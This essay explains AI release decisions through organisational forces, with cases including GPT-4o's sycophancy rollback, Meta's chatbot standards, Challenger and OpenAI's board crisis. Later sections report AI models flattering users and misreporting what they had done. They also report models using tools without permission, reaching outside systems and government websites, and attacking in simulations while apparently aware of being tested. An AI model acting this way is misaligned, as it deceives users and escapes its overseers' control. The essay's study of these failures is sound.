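# How bureaucracy, politics, ideology and reputation inside companies and governments shape AI development

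## What it means to explain AI decisions by forces inside organisations

Companies and governments decide which AI systems to build, test, release and forbid. People often explain these decisions as if each organisation were a single person who knows what they want. Long before modern AI, political scientists and management scholars developed another approach, which explains a decision by factors inside the organisation: its procedures, power struggles among its members, the beliefs those members share and their concern for what others will think of them.

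The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings, which training adjusts. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Training starts with a very large body of text. *Post-training* covers the later stages, which shape how the model answers and acts, for instance by rewarding some responses over others. California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in post-training.

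Many such companies have a *safety framework*, a published policy saying which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. They share thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk, security for the model's weights, and conditions for halting a launch. Under the Californian law, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. In-house use matters because a company's own staff are often a model's first users, so giving them access is part of the *release decision*, the choice of whether,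 when and to whom to make a model available.

### One early release, three explanations

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer has finished post-training a new model. Its test team has planned six weeks of tests, covering help with biological weapons, hacking skill and attempts to escape oversight. The company's safety framework requires an assessment before release but sets no length for it. After four weeks, with a third of the tests still to run, the model has crossed no threshold and the company puts it on sale. Why didn't the company wait two more weeks?

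The political scientist Graham Allison developed three ways of answering such a question, using the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. He set out the argument briefly in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), and the book *Essence of Decision* (1971) made it famous. Bernstein contends in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the book's 1999 edition still fails to explain the crisis.

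Allison's "rational policy" model treats the organisation as a *unitary actor*, a single agent that chooses whichever option best serves its goals. The analyst works backwards from an act to a goal that would make it sensible. On this account, the company skipped the last two weeks of testing because four clean weeks had made a serious problem unlikely, a rival was about to launch, and two weeks of lost sales would cost more than the remaining tests were worth. The blockade can be explained in the same way. Kennedy's advisers considered six courses, from doing nothing to invasion, and the blockade was firm enough to show resolve but still left the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, time to turn his ships around. The model predicts that an option is less likely to be chosen as its disadvantages grow, so the company would have finished its tests if the rival's launch had slipped by a month. But an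 inventive analyst can find a goal to fit almost any act once it has happened. Better evidence would be a paper from before the launch that sets out the options and estimates what the last two weeks of testing might find.

On the "organizational process" model, the tests could be cut without anyone choosing to cut them. The company fixed the launch date months ago, when it booked computing capacity and advertising. Post-training overran by two weeks, so testing began two weeks late, but the launch date didn't move. The release checklist has a box for "interim safety report received" but none for "tests complete". The result looks like a decision from outside, but it came from routines that were each sensible when someone wrote them. Allison writes that "The best explanation of t is t-1", meaning that an organisation's behaviour today is best explained by its behaviour yesterday.

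On Allison's account of the Cuban missile crisis, a routine classification that no one had questioned ruled out Kennedy's first choice, a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and therefore concluded that only extensive bombing would work, with as many as 500 sorties. When civilian experts re-examined this in the second week of the crisis, they found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days, but the blockade was already in place. An investigator who suspects something similar in the AI company would collect checklists, launch calendars and the start and end dates of tests for earlier models. If every release has lost about two weeks of testing, regardless of what rivals were doing, routine is the better explanation.

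In the "bureaucratic politics" model, decisions come from bargaining among people who want different things and have unequal means of getting them. Suppose the head of product has promised the AI model to large customers, and the chief executive is raising money. The head of safety wants the two weeks, but cares more about doubling the number of machines set aside for testing the next model. They settle on a compromise that none of them would have designed: the model ships now, new accounts get no answers on dangerous biology, the tests finish after launch, and the safety team gets its machines. Allison's aphorism for such cases is that where you stand depends on where you sit. His evidence from the Cuban missile crisis concerns which advisers took part in the decision. The blockade became a serious option once Robert McNamara, Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, the advisers the president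 trusted most, united behind it. Allison argues that if the crisis had come in April 1961, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen would not have been in the inner group, and an air strike would most probably have followed.

Bargains of this sort leave poor records. Documents tend to hide them, each participant knows one small piece, and memories soon take on colour. Allison's remedy is to interview many participants early, which an outsider studying a private company can seldom do. Some observations nevertheless separate the explanations without any access to the room:

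| Observation | If the company is a unitary actor | If procedures produced the release | If bargaining produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival postpones its launch | The company finishes its tests | The launch date stands | The date moves only if the news weakens the head of product |
| Week three brings an alarming result | Release waits until the company understands it | Release waits only if a rule ties that result to a halt | Release waits if the head of safety has the standing to insist |
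| A new head of safety arrives, with the same information | Nothing changes | Nothing changes until someone rewrites the checklist | The terms of release change |
| Earlier releases | Testing time varies with the stakes | Testing falls short by similar amounts | Testing time varies with who held which post |

Real cases rarely fit just one model. On 4 October 1962 American intelligence chiefs decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles did not take place until 14 October. In between, the State Department pressed for less risky means, such as drones, while the Air Force and the CIA disputed whose pilot should fly. Allison explains the delay first by organisational jurisdictions and then by bargaining, and both explanations are credible. The models are more useful for classifying the separate causes within a case than the case as a whole. In the constructed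 release, for example, the late start to testing came from procedure, and the ban on biology questions came from a bargain.

A company can reasonably use a checklist in place of a calculation when it has no way to do the calculation. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, lists what full rationality would require: knowledge of every alternative, knowledge of the consequences of each, certainty about how to value them, and a common measure for comparing them. No one deciding on a release has these. There is no known formula relating two more weeks of testing to the chance of a disaster, or for weighing that chance against revenue. Simon calls reasonable choice within such limits *bounded rationality*. People search until they find an option that meets a standard they have set, and then stop, which he calls satisficing. They also replace a remote goal with a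 nearby one they can measure, and divide the problem among specialists. Simon saw this in Milwaukee in 1934–5, where two agencies jointly ran the city's playgrounds and constantly quarrelled over money, although their heads seemed to agree on the aims and neither seemed to be trying to gain power. One agency saw a playground as a green space to maintain, and the other saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. Neither could calculate the return on an extra dollar, so each pursued its own nearby goal. "Launch on the date" and "complete the tests" are also nearby goals that people use when they cannot calculate what a decision will bring.

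### The four forces

Allison's second and third models supply two of the four forces that act on AI decisions inside organisations. *Bureaucratic force* is the effect that procedures, divided responsibilities, schedules and internal measures of success have on a decision. In the example, the checklist and the immovable date have this effect. *Political force* is the effect of bargaining and coercion among people or bodies with different interests and unequal power, such as the trade of two weeks for more machines. It also acts between organisations, as when a ministry pressures a company.

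*Ideological force* is the effect of shared beliefs about what AI will do and what people should do about it. Staff who are convinced that a less careful rival will otherwise launch first may see an early launch as the safe choice. *Reputational force* is the effect of expected praise or blame from customers, staff, investors, officials and the public. It can push an organisation to launch a model for fear of looking slow, or to wait for fear of bad press if the model helps someone build a weapon.

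A company or government treated as a single actor could also hold beliefs and care about its reputation. Allison partly allows for this, noting variants of the rational model in which a nation's habits of mind narrow the goals or options it considers. Ideology and reputation are matters of internal organisation because they vary with the people inside. Hiring changes which beliefs are common. A company's lawyers, researchers and sales staff each fear blame from a different audience, and which of these fears affects a decision depends on who is in the meeting.

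Bureaucracy, politics, ideology and reputation are each defined here by their effect on decisions. One of these forces acted on a decision if the decision would have been different without the procedure, the bargain, the belief or the expected blame. The definitions therefore apply to one decision at a time, which matters when motives are unclear.

Suppose the head of a government AI office tells a budget committee that China will take the lead unless the office's funding doubles. The committee's vote and the official's choice of argument are separate decisions and can have separate causes. If members vote for the money because they believe there is a race with China, ideology explains the vote, whether or not the official was sincere. It is harder to tell whether the official made the argument out of belief or as a tactic. The best evidence comes from situations where belief and the office's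 interest would lead to different actions. An official who truly feared losing to China would accept that another agency should have the money if it were better placed to win, and would spend part of the new budget on protecting models from theft. An official using the race only to win funding would probably do neither, and might stop mentioning China after the vote.

Often no such occasion arises. The essay *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* describes a world where "arguments are often post-hoc justifications for power-seeking behavior". That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that any particular speaker is insincere. Allison's material suggests a less cynical reading. In an old dispute over the B-36 bomber, an admiral called the plane a bad gamble with national security, and the Air Force secretary praised what it could do with an atomic bomb. Neither position surprised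 anyone, and both men may have believed what they said. People's positions shape what they come to believe, and Simon observes that where goals are ambiguous, self-interest can influence how people frame them "in subtle, and not so subtle, ways". In Allison's account, players who express doubt also lose to players who are sure, so a leader who half believes a claim about China may present it to the committee as a flat prediction. Without better evidence, the defensible conclusion is that political force explains the request and ideological force explains the vote, while the leader's own belief remains an open question.

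Suppose a chief executive funds a safety team mainly because talented researchers prefer to join companies with a serious one. Reputational force, with prospective staff as the audience, then explains the team's budget, but the motive for funding the team, whether cynical or sincere, doesn't determine whether it affects releases. If the team must sign off before a launch, it exerts bureaucratic force. If its head can threaten to resign in public, it has political force as well. If it writes reports that no one with authority over the launch has to read, it has no effect on the release decision, however good the reports are. Seeing what happens when the team objects to a launch would help show whether it affects releases, and seeing what happens to its budget when researchers become easy to hire would help show whether recruiting explains its funding.

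### Competition and technical limits

Market competition is the pressure that rivals' products put on a company's sales, funding and staff. It is not one of the four forces because it would affect a company just as strongly if that company acted as a single decision-maker. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) reports, for example, that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Executives know that if their company holds back, another may take the business.

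Competition affects a release decision through people and rules inside the company, so its influence is hard to separate from theirs. According to GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some developers' safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. A company without such a rule could face the same competitor and have to debate whether to weaken its safeguards. Comparing cases helps separate competition from internal causes. If two developers face the same rivals but test for different lengths of time, competition alone cannot explain the difference. If one developer tests less each time a rival draws near, while its staff and rules stay the same, competition is the likelier cause. Allison similarly argues that the strategic problem in Cuba made some strong American reaction probable, while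 the government's inner workings explain why that reaction was a blockade. In the constructed release, competition may explain the hurry, but internal factors are needed to explain the choice of which tests to drop.

A limit is technical if no change in staff, authority or goodwill would remove it. Suppose a test of how much a model helps with laboratory work takes six weeks. The limit is technical if the cell cultures need that long to grow. If the delay arises because three people share one set of machines with the product team, the cause is bureaucratic, or political if someone fought to keep it that way. Company statements can obscure the cause, since "the tests could not be finished in time" is true in all these cases.

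## How company procedures decide what is tested and released

After training a model, a company has to set a launch date, test the model, decide which results are good enough and brief whoever approves the release. Company procedures settle much of this before anyone has tried the finished model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published enough about its procedures for an outsider to follow a model through them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment to staff under close monitoring, and external deployment to customers.

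### From finished training to release

In the hypothetical release described earlier, a launch date fixed in advance cut the testing short. A fixed date also affects which tests are dropped. If a team runs its quick automated tests first and leaves the ones that need volunteers or laboratory work for later, a shortened schedule removes the slow ones. If a fault turns up in the last week, there is no time to retrain the model and test it again, so the company must either miss its date or release a hasty patch. If the rule had been to launch six weeks after the model was final, the same people with the same opinions could have repaired the fault and launched on schedule.

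OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company then ran on ChatGPT updates. Automated tests scored the model on mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also talked with it at length, which they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mainly tested for harm that a malicious user could do, and for the most capable models they included red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and looking at their ratings and patterns of use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside.

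Who a tester reports to can matter as much as the tester's skill. Suppose the safety team reports to the head of product, who sets its budget, hears its results first and earns a bonus for launching on time. Even if the head of product puts no pressure on anyone, a tester with two half-confirmed worries and one slot in the weekly meeting will probably raise only the one that is easier to defend. If the team reported to someone with no launch target, both worries might be heard.

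Companies also have to decide what counts as passing a test. In early 2025, OpenAI's tests for misuse could block a launch, but its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) served mostly to track progress, so a poor result on those had no automatic consequence. METR noted that the safety policies of xAI and Magic rely much more heavily than most on benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores. A numerical threshold is hard to argue away under pressure, but it doesn't catch faults that nobody thought to measure.

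Safety reviewers can have less power to stop a release than they appear to. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Reviewers' influence also depends on what happens when they don't respond. If an overworked reviewer says nothing, a launch that needs their signature is held back, but one that proceeds unless someone objects goes ahead.

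The people who vote on a release rarely read the full test results. Suppose a tester's doubt passes through three managers, each of whom writes a shorter summary and keeps the doubt four times out of five. The chance that it reaches the voters is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The doubt can be lost without any manager hiding anything, and each could defend cutting it. A test score of 94%, by contrast, will stay in all three summaries because it is already short.

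### The testers' doubts about GPT-4o

In April 2025, the people deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, heard a doubt about it but gave more weight to a score. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

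OpenAI traced this to several changes in post-training, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. Together, the company believes, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its review gives this picture of the evidence before launch:

| Check | Result |
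|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good, including those of behaviour |
| A/B test | The small group of users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off; some worried about changes in tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI went ahead with the launch because of positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

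The user metrics were weak evidence because training had just rewarded the model for earning users' approval, and the A/B test then checked, among other things, whether users approved. A model that has learned to please users will do well on such a test whether or not it is good for them. The expert testers were the only listed check that did not depend on a score, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process, so nobody was required to use it.

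In the company's defence, "slightly off" was a vague warning. OpenAI had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and testers may well have complained about good ones. Without knowing how often they did, an outsider can't say that trusting the numbers was a foolish general policy, though it certainly offered no protection against this kind of fault. The review is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, so its early explanation of the training failure deserves some caution. Its admission that testers had raised doubts is easier to believe, because it made the company look worse.

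OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results looked good.

### Meta's approved rules for chatbots

Adding reviewers does not necessarily prevent harmful rules from being approved. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the company's chatbots. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child, but not describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages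 after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

Those departments approved passages that the company disowned as soon as a journalist asked about them. Perhaps the reviewers read the passages and agreed with them. Or perhaps each department checked only for its own concerns: lawyers looked for liability, policy staff for trouble with regulators, and engineers for rules that a contractor could apply consistently. All three could then approve a long document without anyone judging a particular paragraph as a whole, and each could hold the other two responsible. Horwitz's reporting establishes who approved the rules but not which of these happened. Either way, the written standard had an effect that a single bad decision would not have had, since a contractor who doubted such a reply could look it up and find it permitted.

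### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

A procedure can also go wrong gradually, with every step recorded and approved. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known study of this. It is about the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan coined the phrase *normalisation of deviance* to describe how people gradually come to accept departures from a safety rule because earlier ones did no visible harm.

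The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The design assumed that the gas would not damage the rings. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found a ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. They investigated, found a plausible local cause and judged the risk acceptable. Later tests indicated that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches. The engineers now expected some damage, although any damage meant that the joint was not working as designed. When more rings came back with erosion below that limit, reviewers took the flights as support for their analysis. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that hot gas had blown past a primary ring, and reviewers accepted that too. Later that year, NASA placed a formal constraint on launching with the joint in this state,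 then repeatedly waived it.

The forecast for the Challenger launch was far colder than for any earlier flight. On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the booster joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature at the coldest earlier launch. NASA officials attacked the reasoning. The engineers' own evidence included damage on a warm flight, so the link between cold and damage looked weak. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager. They then recommended launching. The most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch never heard about the argument.

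Better use of data that NASA already had could have changed the discussion before the Challenger launch. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident included the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights below 65°F but on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular account that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. NASA's engineering culture required numbers, and the Thiokol engineers had only a strong suspicion and a poor chart. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, was harsher. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, quotes his finding that officials altered the safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments"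 so that flights could go ahead on time. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, and engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions. Vaughan's account fits the years of documented reviews better, while Feynman's fits the pressure of the final evening. Vaughan's is more worrying for anyone designing safeguards, because an inspector checking for compliance would have found that staff had largely followed procedure.

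The security researcher Johann Rehberger sees the same drift in AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) summarises his argument that companies let unreliable models take consequential actions based on text that an attacker might have planted. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies relax human oversight and come to treat the absence of a successful attack as proof of security.

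The comparison with Challenger has limits. Engineers knew what an undamaged O-ring looked like and could inspect the rings after a flight. Nobody writes an equivalent specification for everything a language model might do, so it is often unclear what the model's behaviour has deviated from. *Organizational Risks*, a 2023 survey of how accidents happen in hazardous industries and might happen in AI, notes that reactors still have accidents even though engineers understand them far better than AI. Normalisation of deviance applies more clearly to a developer's own procedures, for example if its policy requires six weeks of testing and the last four models got five, four, four and three.

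A clean record is also much better evidence about ordinary faults in a chatbot than it was about the safety of the space shuttle. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each flight carried the same independent risk, p, the chance of 24 successes would be (1 − p)^24, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 12%. The record was therefore compatible with losing roughly one flight in nine. A chatbot may have a million conversations in a short time, and if none of them showed a certain fault, the same reasoning would put the fault's rate below about three in a million. But that record is poor evidence about attackers who haven't tried yet or harm that no one can see in a transcript, and it does not carry over to the next model.

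OpenAI restored the older version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas NASA could not call a shuttle back after launch. Developers can reverse a release this way only while they control all the copies, so nobody can recall a model whose weights are public or stolen.

### What review steps are good for

Reviews also catch mistakes, despite the problems procedure caused in the cases so far. *Organizational Risks* recounts an accident at OpenAI in which researchers cleaning up their code flipped the sign of a reward by mistake. They had meant to train a model to write helpful, uplifting text, but it learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. A rule requiring a second person to check the first hour's output would probably have caught the error.

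Adding checks before a release catches more faults but also delays more sound releases. Suppose a release has to pass three checks, each of which catches 70% of serious faults and wrongly holds up 10% of sound releases. If the checks fail independently, only 2.7% of the faults get through (0.3³), but 27% of the sound releases are delayed unnecessarily (1 − 0.9³). People who complain about bureaucracy see these delays every month, but they see little evidence of the faults that never reached the public.

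The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the tests are independent. GPT-4o's automated tests and A/B test had the same blind spot, so passing both gave OpenAI less evidence than passing two independent tests would have. A third test of the same kind would have added delay and little safety. Allowing a tester to block the launch on a hunch might have added a good deal of safety as well as delay.

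*Reflections on safety* recommends the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies submarine hulls, to AI developers. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since the programme began in 1963. The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, was uncertified because of schedule pressure. The programme's success may not carry over to AI, because submarine hulls change more slowly than AI models and hull inspectors know what to look for.

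Review also slows corrections. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, and began a full rollback the next day. If those changes had needed the same weeks of testing as a new model, millions of people would have kept using the faulty version. A sensible procedure lets a company return to an earlier version faster than it can release a new one.

### Why a plan to pause is hard to carry out

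Many safety plans assume that a developer will stop when tests show that the next step is too dangerous. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (Raemon, 2023) examines one such plan, in which a company builds a fairly weak AI, uses it to find ways to control a stronger one, and repeats. Before each step, the company's leaders ask whether the next model is safe to run, and if they can't answer, they pause indefinitely. Raemon assumes for the sake of argument that the technical side works, but doubts that an ordinary company could carry out the rest of the plan.

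Ordinary problems can get in the way of pausing work on a dangerous model. Staff who don't believe in the danger will follow the letter of a safety rule but work around its purpose, especially if they have met pointless rules before. Signs of trouble are subtle, and people are slow to notice signs that would force them to abandon a large project. Once a pause begins, hundreds of people need something to do. If their manager gives them nothing, some will carry on making the model more capable, but finding them other work takes attention away from the dangerous model. Employees who expect to lose their jobs in a pause will make it unpleasant even to plan one. Researchers who disagree with the pause can leave and take what they know to a less careful company.

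Raemon concludes that leaders need a concrete plan for stopping that staff know about and accept in advance, with someone in charge of it who has the chief executive's clear backing. The evidence is modest. It consists of experience as a manager, a conversation with a former laboratory worker, and a hospital group's claim, which Raemon does not entirely trust, that it had fewer serious accidents after eight years of effort. According to the former laboratory worker, laboratories handling more dangerous material face stricter rules, so their leaders argue for the lowest danger category they can defend, and their staff do the least that the category requires. An AI company whose safeguards depend on a capability threshold has the same incentive to conclude that its model falls just below the threshold.

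### How OpenAI came to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did stop more than once in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August the company said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had "critical" hacking ability. Its framework then required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Unlike the laboratory leaders Raemon describes, OpenAI did not settle on the most convenient category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold, and the company launched GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards.

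Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks unaided, an ability customers pay for.

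Test results help explain why the objection succeeded. The people who doubted GPT-6.1 Astra could point to poor results on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want from it, and could compare them with the previous model's results. Those who doubted GPT-4o in 2025 had only a feeling, and all the measurements contradicted it. At the start of that year, a bad result for deception could not by itself stop a launch at OpenAI, but after the sycophancy episode the company promised that it could. Outsiders cannot easily establish whether this promise decided the matter, but stopping GPT-6.1 Astra is what one would expect if OpenAI had kept it.

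OpenAI also lost fairly little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Customers missed an improvement but still had a very capable product. According to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI also intended to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so most of the expensive early training would still be useful. But Jackson notes that the company lost a launch on the eve of its developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to its rival Anthropic.

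The leadership had already said publicly that it wanted to go more slowly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the company paused training of its most advanced models in September, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was calling for the industry to slow down, so a safety team that asked for a delay that week was asking the leadership to do what he was recommending to the whole industry.

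Raemon's argument holds up fairly well. The training pauses show that a large developer can stop work, which some readers of the 2023 essay might have doubted. But the pauses came after models had got into other people's systems, and the plan Raemon examined depends on stopping before that happens. Shelving one version while keeping its base model is also a much smaller step than halting indefinitely. On the day the news broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed moving the check earlier by requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

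If a new model need only be as safe as the previous one, whatever the company accepted last time becomes the standard, a problem that Vaughan's readers will recognise. On the same day, Jackson reports, Britain's AI Security Institute published a finding that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, though it often appeared aware that it was in a simulation. A fixed limit on deception or unauthorised action would avoid tying the standard to the previous model, provided no one could quietly raise the limit when a launch was due.

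## Who holds power inside AI companies: boards, executives and staff

A safety team that objects to a launch, as OpenAI's did to GPT-6.1 Astra, needs the agreement of someone with the authority to stop it. A company's legal documents specify who has that authority, but the people who hold it do not always get their way. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but agreed to take him back four days later.

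### Votes, shares and charters

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Founders can escape this control by keeping shares with extra votes. A founder who owns 13% of a company's shares, each carrying ten votes, has about 60% of the votes if everyone else's shares carry one, and so can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares of this kind and could replace directors who tried to remove him.

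A charter can also give control to people who own little or nothing. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. When it set up a profit-making company in 2019 to attract investors, the non-profit's board kept control so that its mission would come before investors' returns. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns less than a quarter of the shares but appoints the directors. Anthropic's founders created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company but can choose a majority of its board.

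### Skills, money and information

Practical power comes mainly from controlling something the company can't easily replace, which for top researchers is their skill. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, repeats a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model, but adds that the number has grown. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for researchers pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

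Executives and investors control the money and the computers. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A researcher who resigns in protest takes away know-how but not the computers. The Brookings author thinks staff have more power than chief executives, but concedes that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone.

Executives also control much of what directors and staff know. Directors learn about a company's tests and contracts mostly from the managers they supervise. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志 about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, describes an early dispute over what staff had been told. After OpenAI agreed to a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019, some members of Dario Amodei's research team thought Microsoft had obtained more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them. Amodei later left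 and co-founded Anthropic.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the 2023 crisis, gave a more serious example. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reported her sworn testimony that Altman once told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Murati now runs a competing company and was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't settle whether her account is right. If she is right, anyone who took Altman's word would have let the model through without review, even though nobody had changed the rule.

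### How OpenAI's board lost

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, told him on a video call. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati had expressed doubts about Altman to directors, and she, Sutskever and another director, Helen Toner, had begun to document his actions. Directors had been surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

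The board made Murati interim chief executive but was reluctant to tell staff why it had dismissed Altman. At one meeting, she and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. Microsoft, by then OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing, offered to hire Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman. Staff then wrote to the board, threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Poaches Altman for AI Research Team* (2023) quotes their statement that Microsoft had promised "positions for all OpenAI employees".

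By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati and Sutskever were among them, according to Zahn's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (2023), and 中国企业家杂志 reported that Murati signed first. Three directors held out that evening but soon gave in. All but one of the directors who voted to remove Altman have since left the board.

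OpenAI's staff and Microsoft could defeat the board without disputing its legal authority. The staff letter accused the directors of saying that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. That was a coherent position for the board of a non-profit, and a threat to let OpenAI collapse might have frightened investors. But Microsoft's offer to hire the staff made the threat much weaker, because if OpenAI collapsed, the same people would do the same work at Microsoft without a non-profit overseeing them.

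The signatures are weaker evidence about what staff thought of Altman's honesty, because an employee could believe the board's complaint and still sign. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Staff also had no detailed account of what Altman had done, so they had little to weigh against losing their company. The directors might have prevailed if they had explained themselves on the first day and won Microsoft's support beforehand, but we can't tell from a single case.

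### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people can respond when they think an organisation is going wrong. They can leave (*exit*) or try to change it by complaining, arguing or protesting (*voice*). A credible threat to leave makes managers more willing to listen. The OpenAI letter combined the two, and staff had little to lose by leaving because Microsoft had promised them all jobs.

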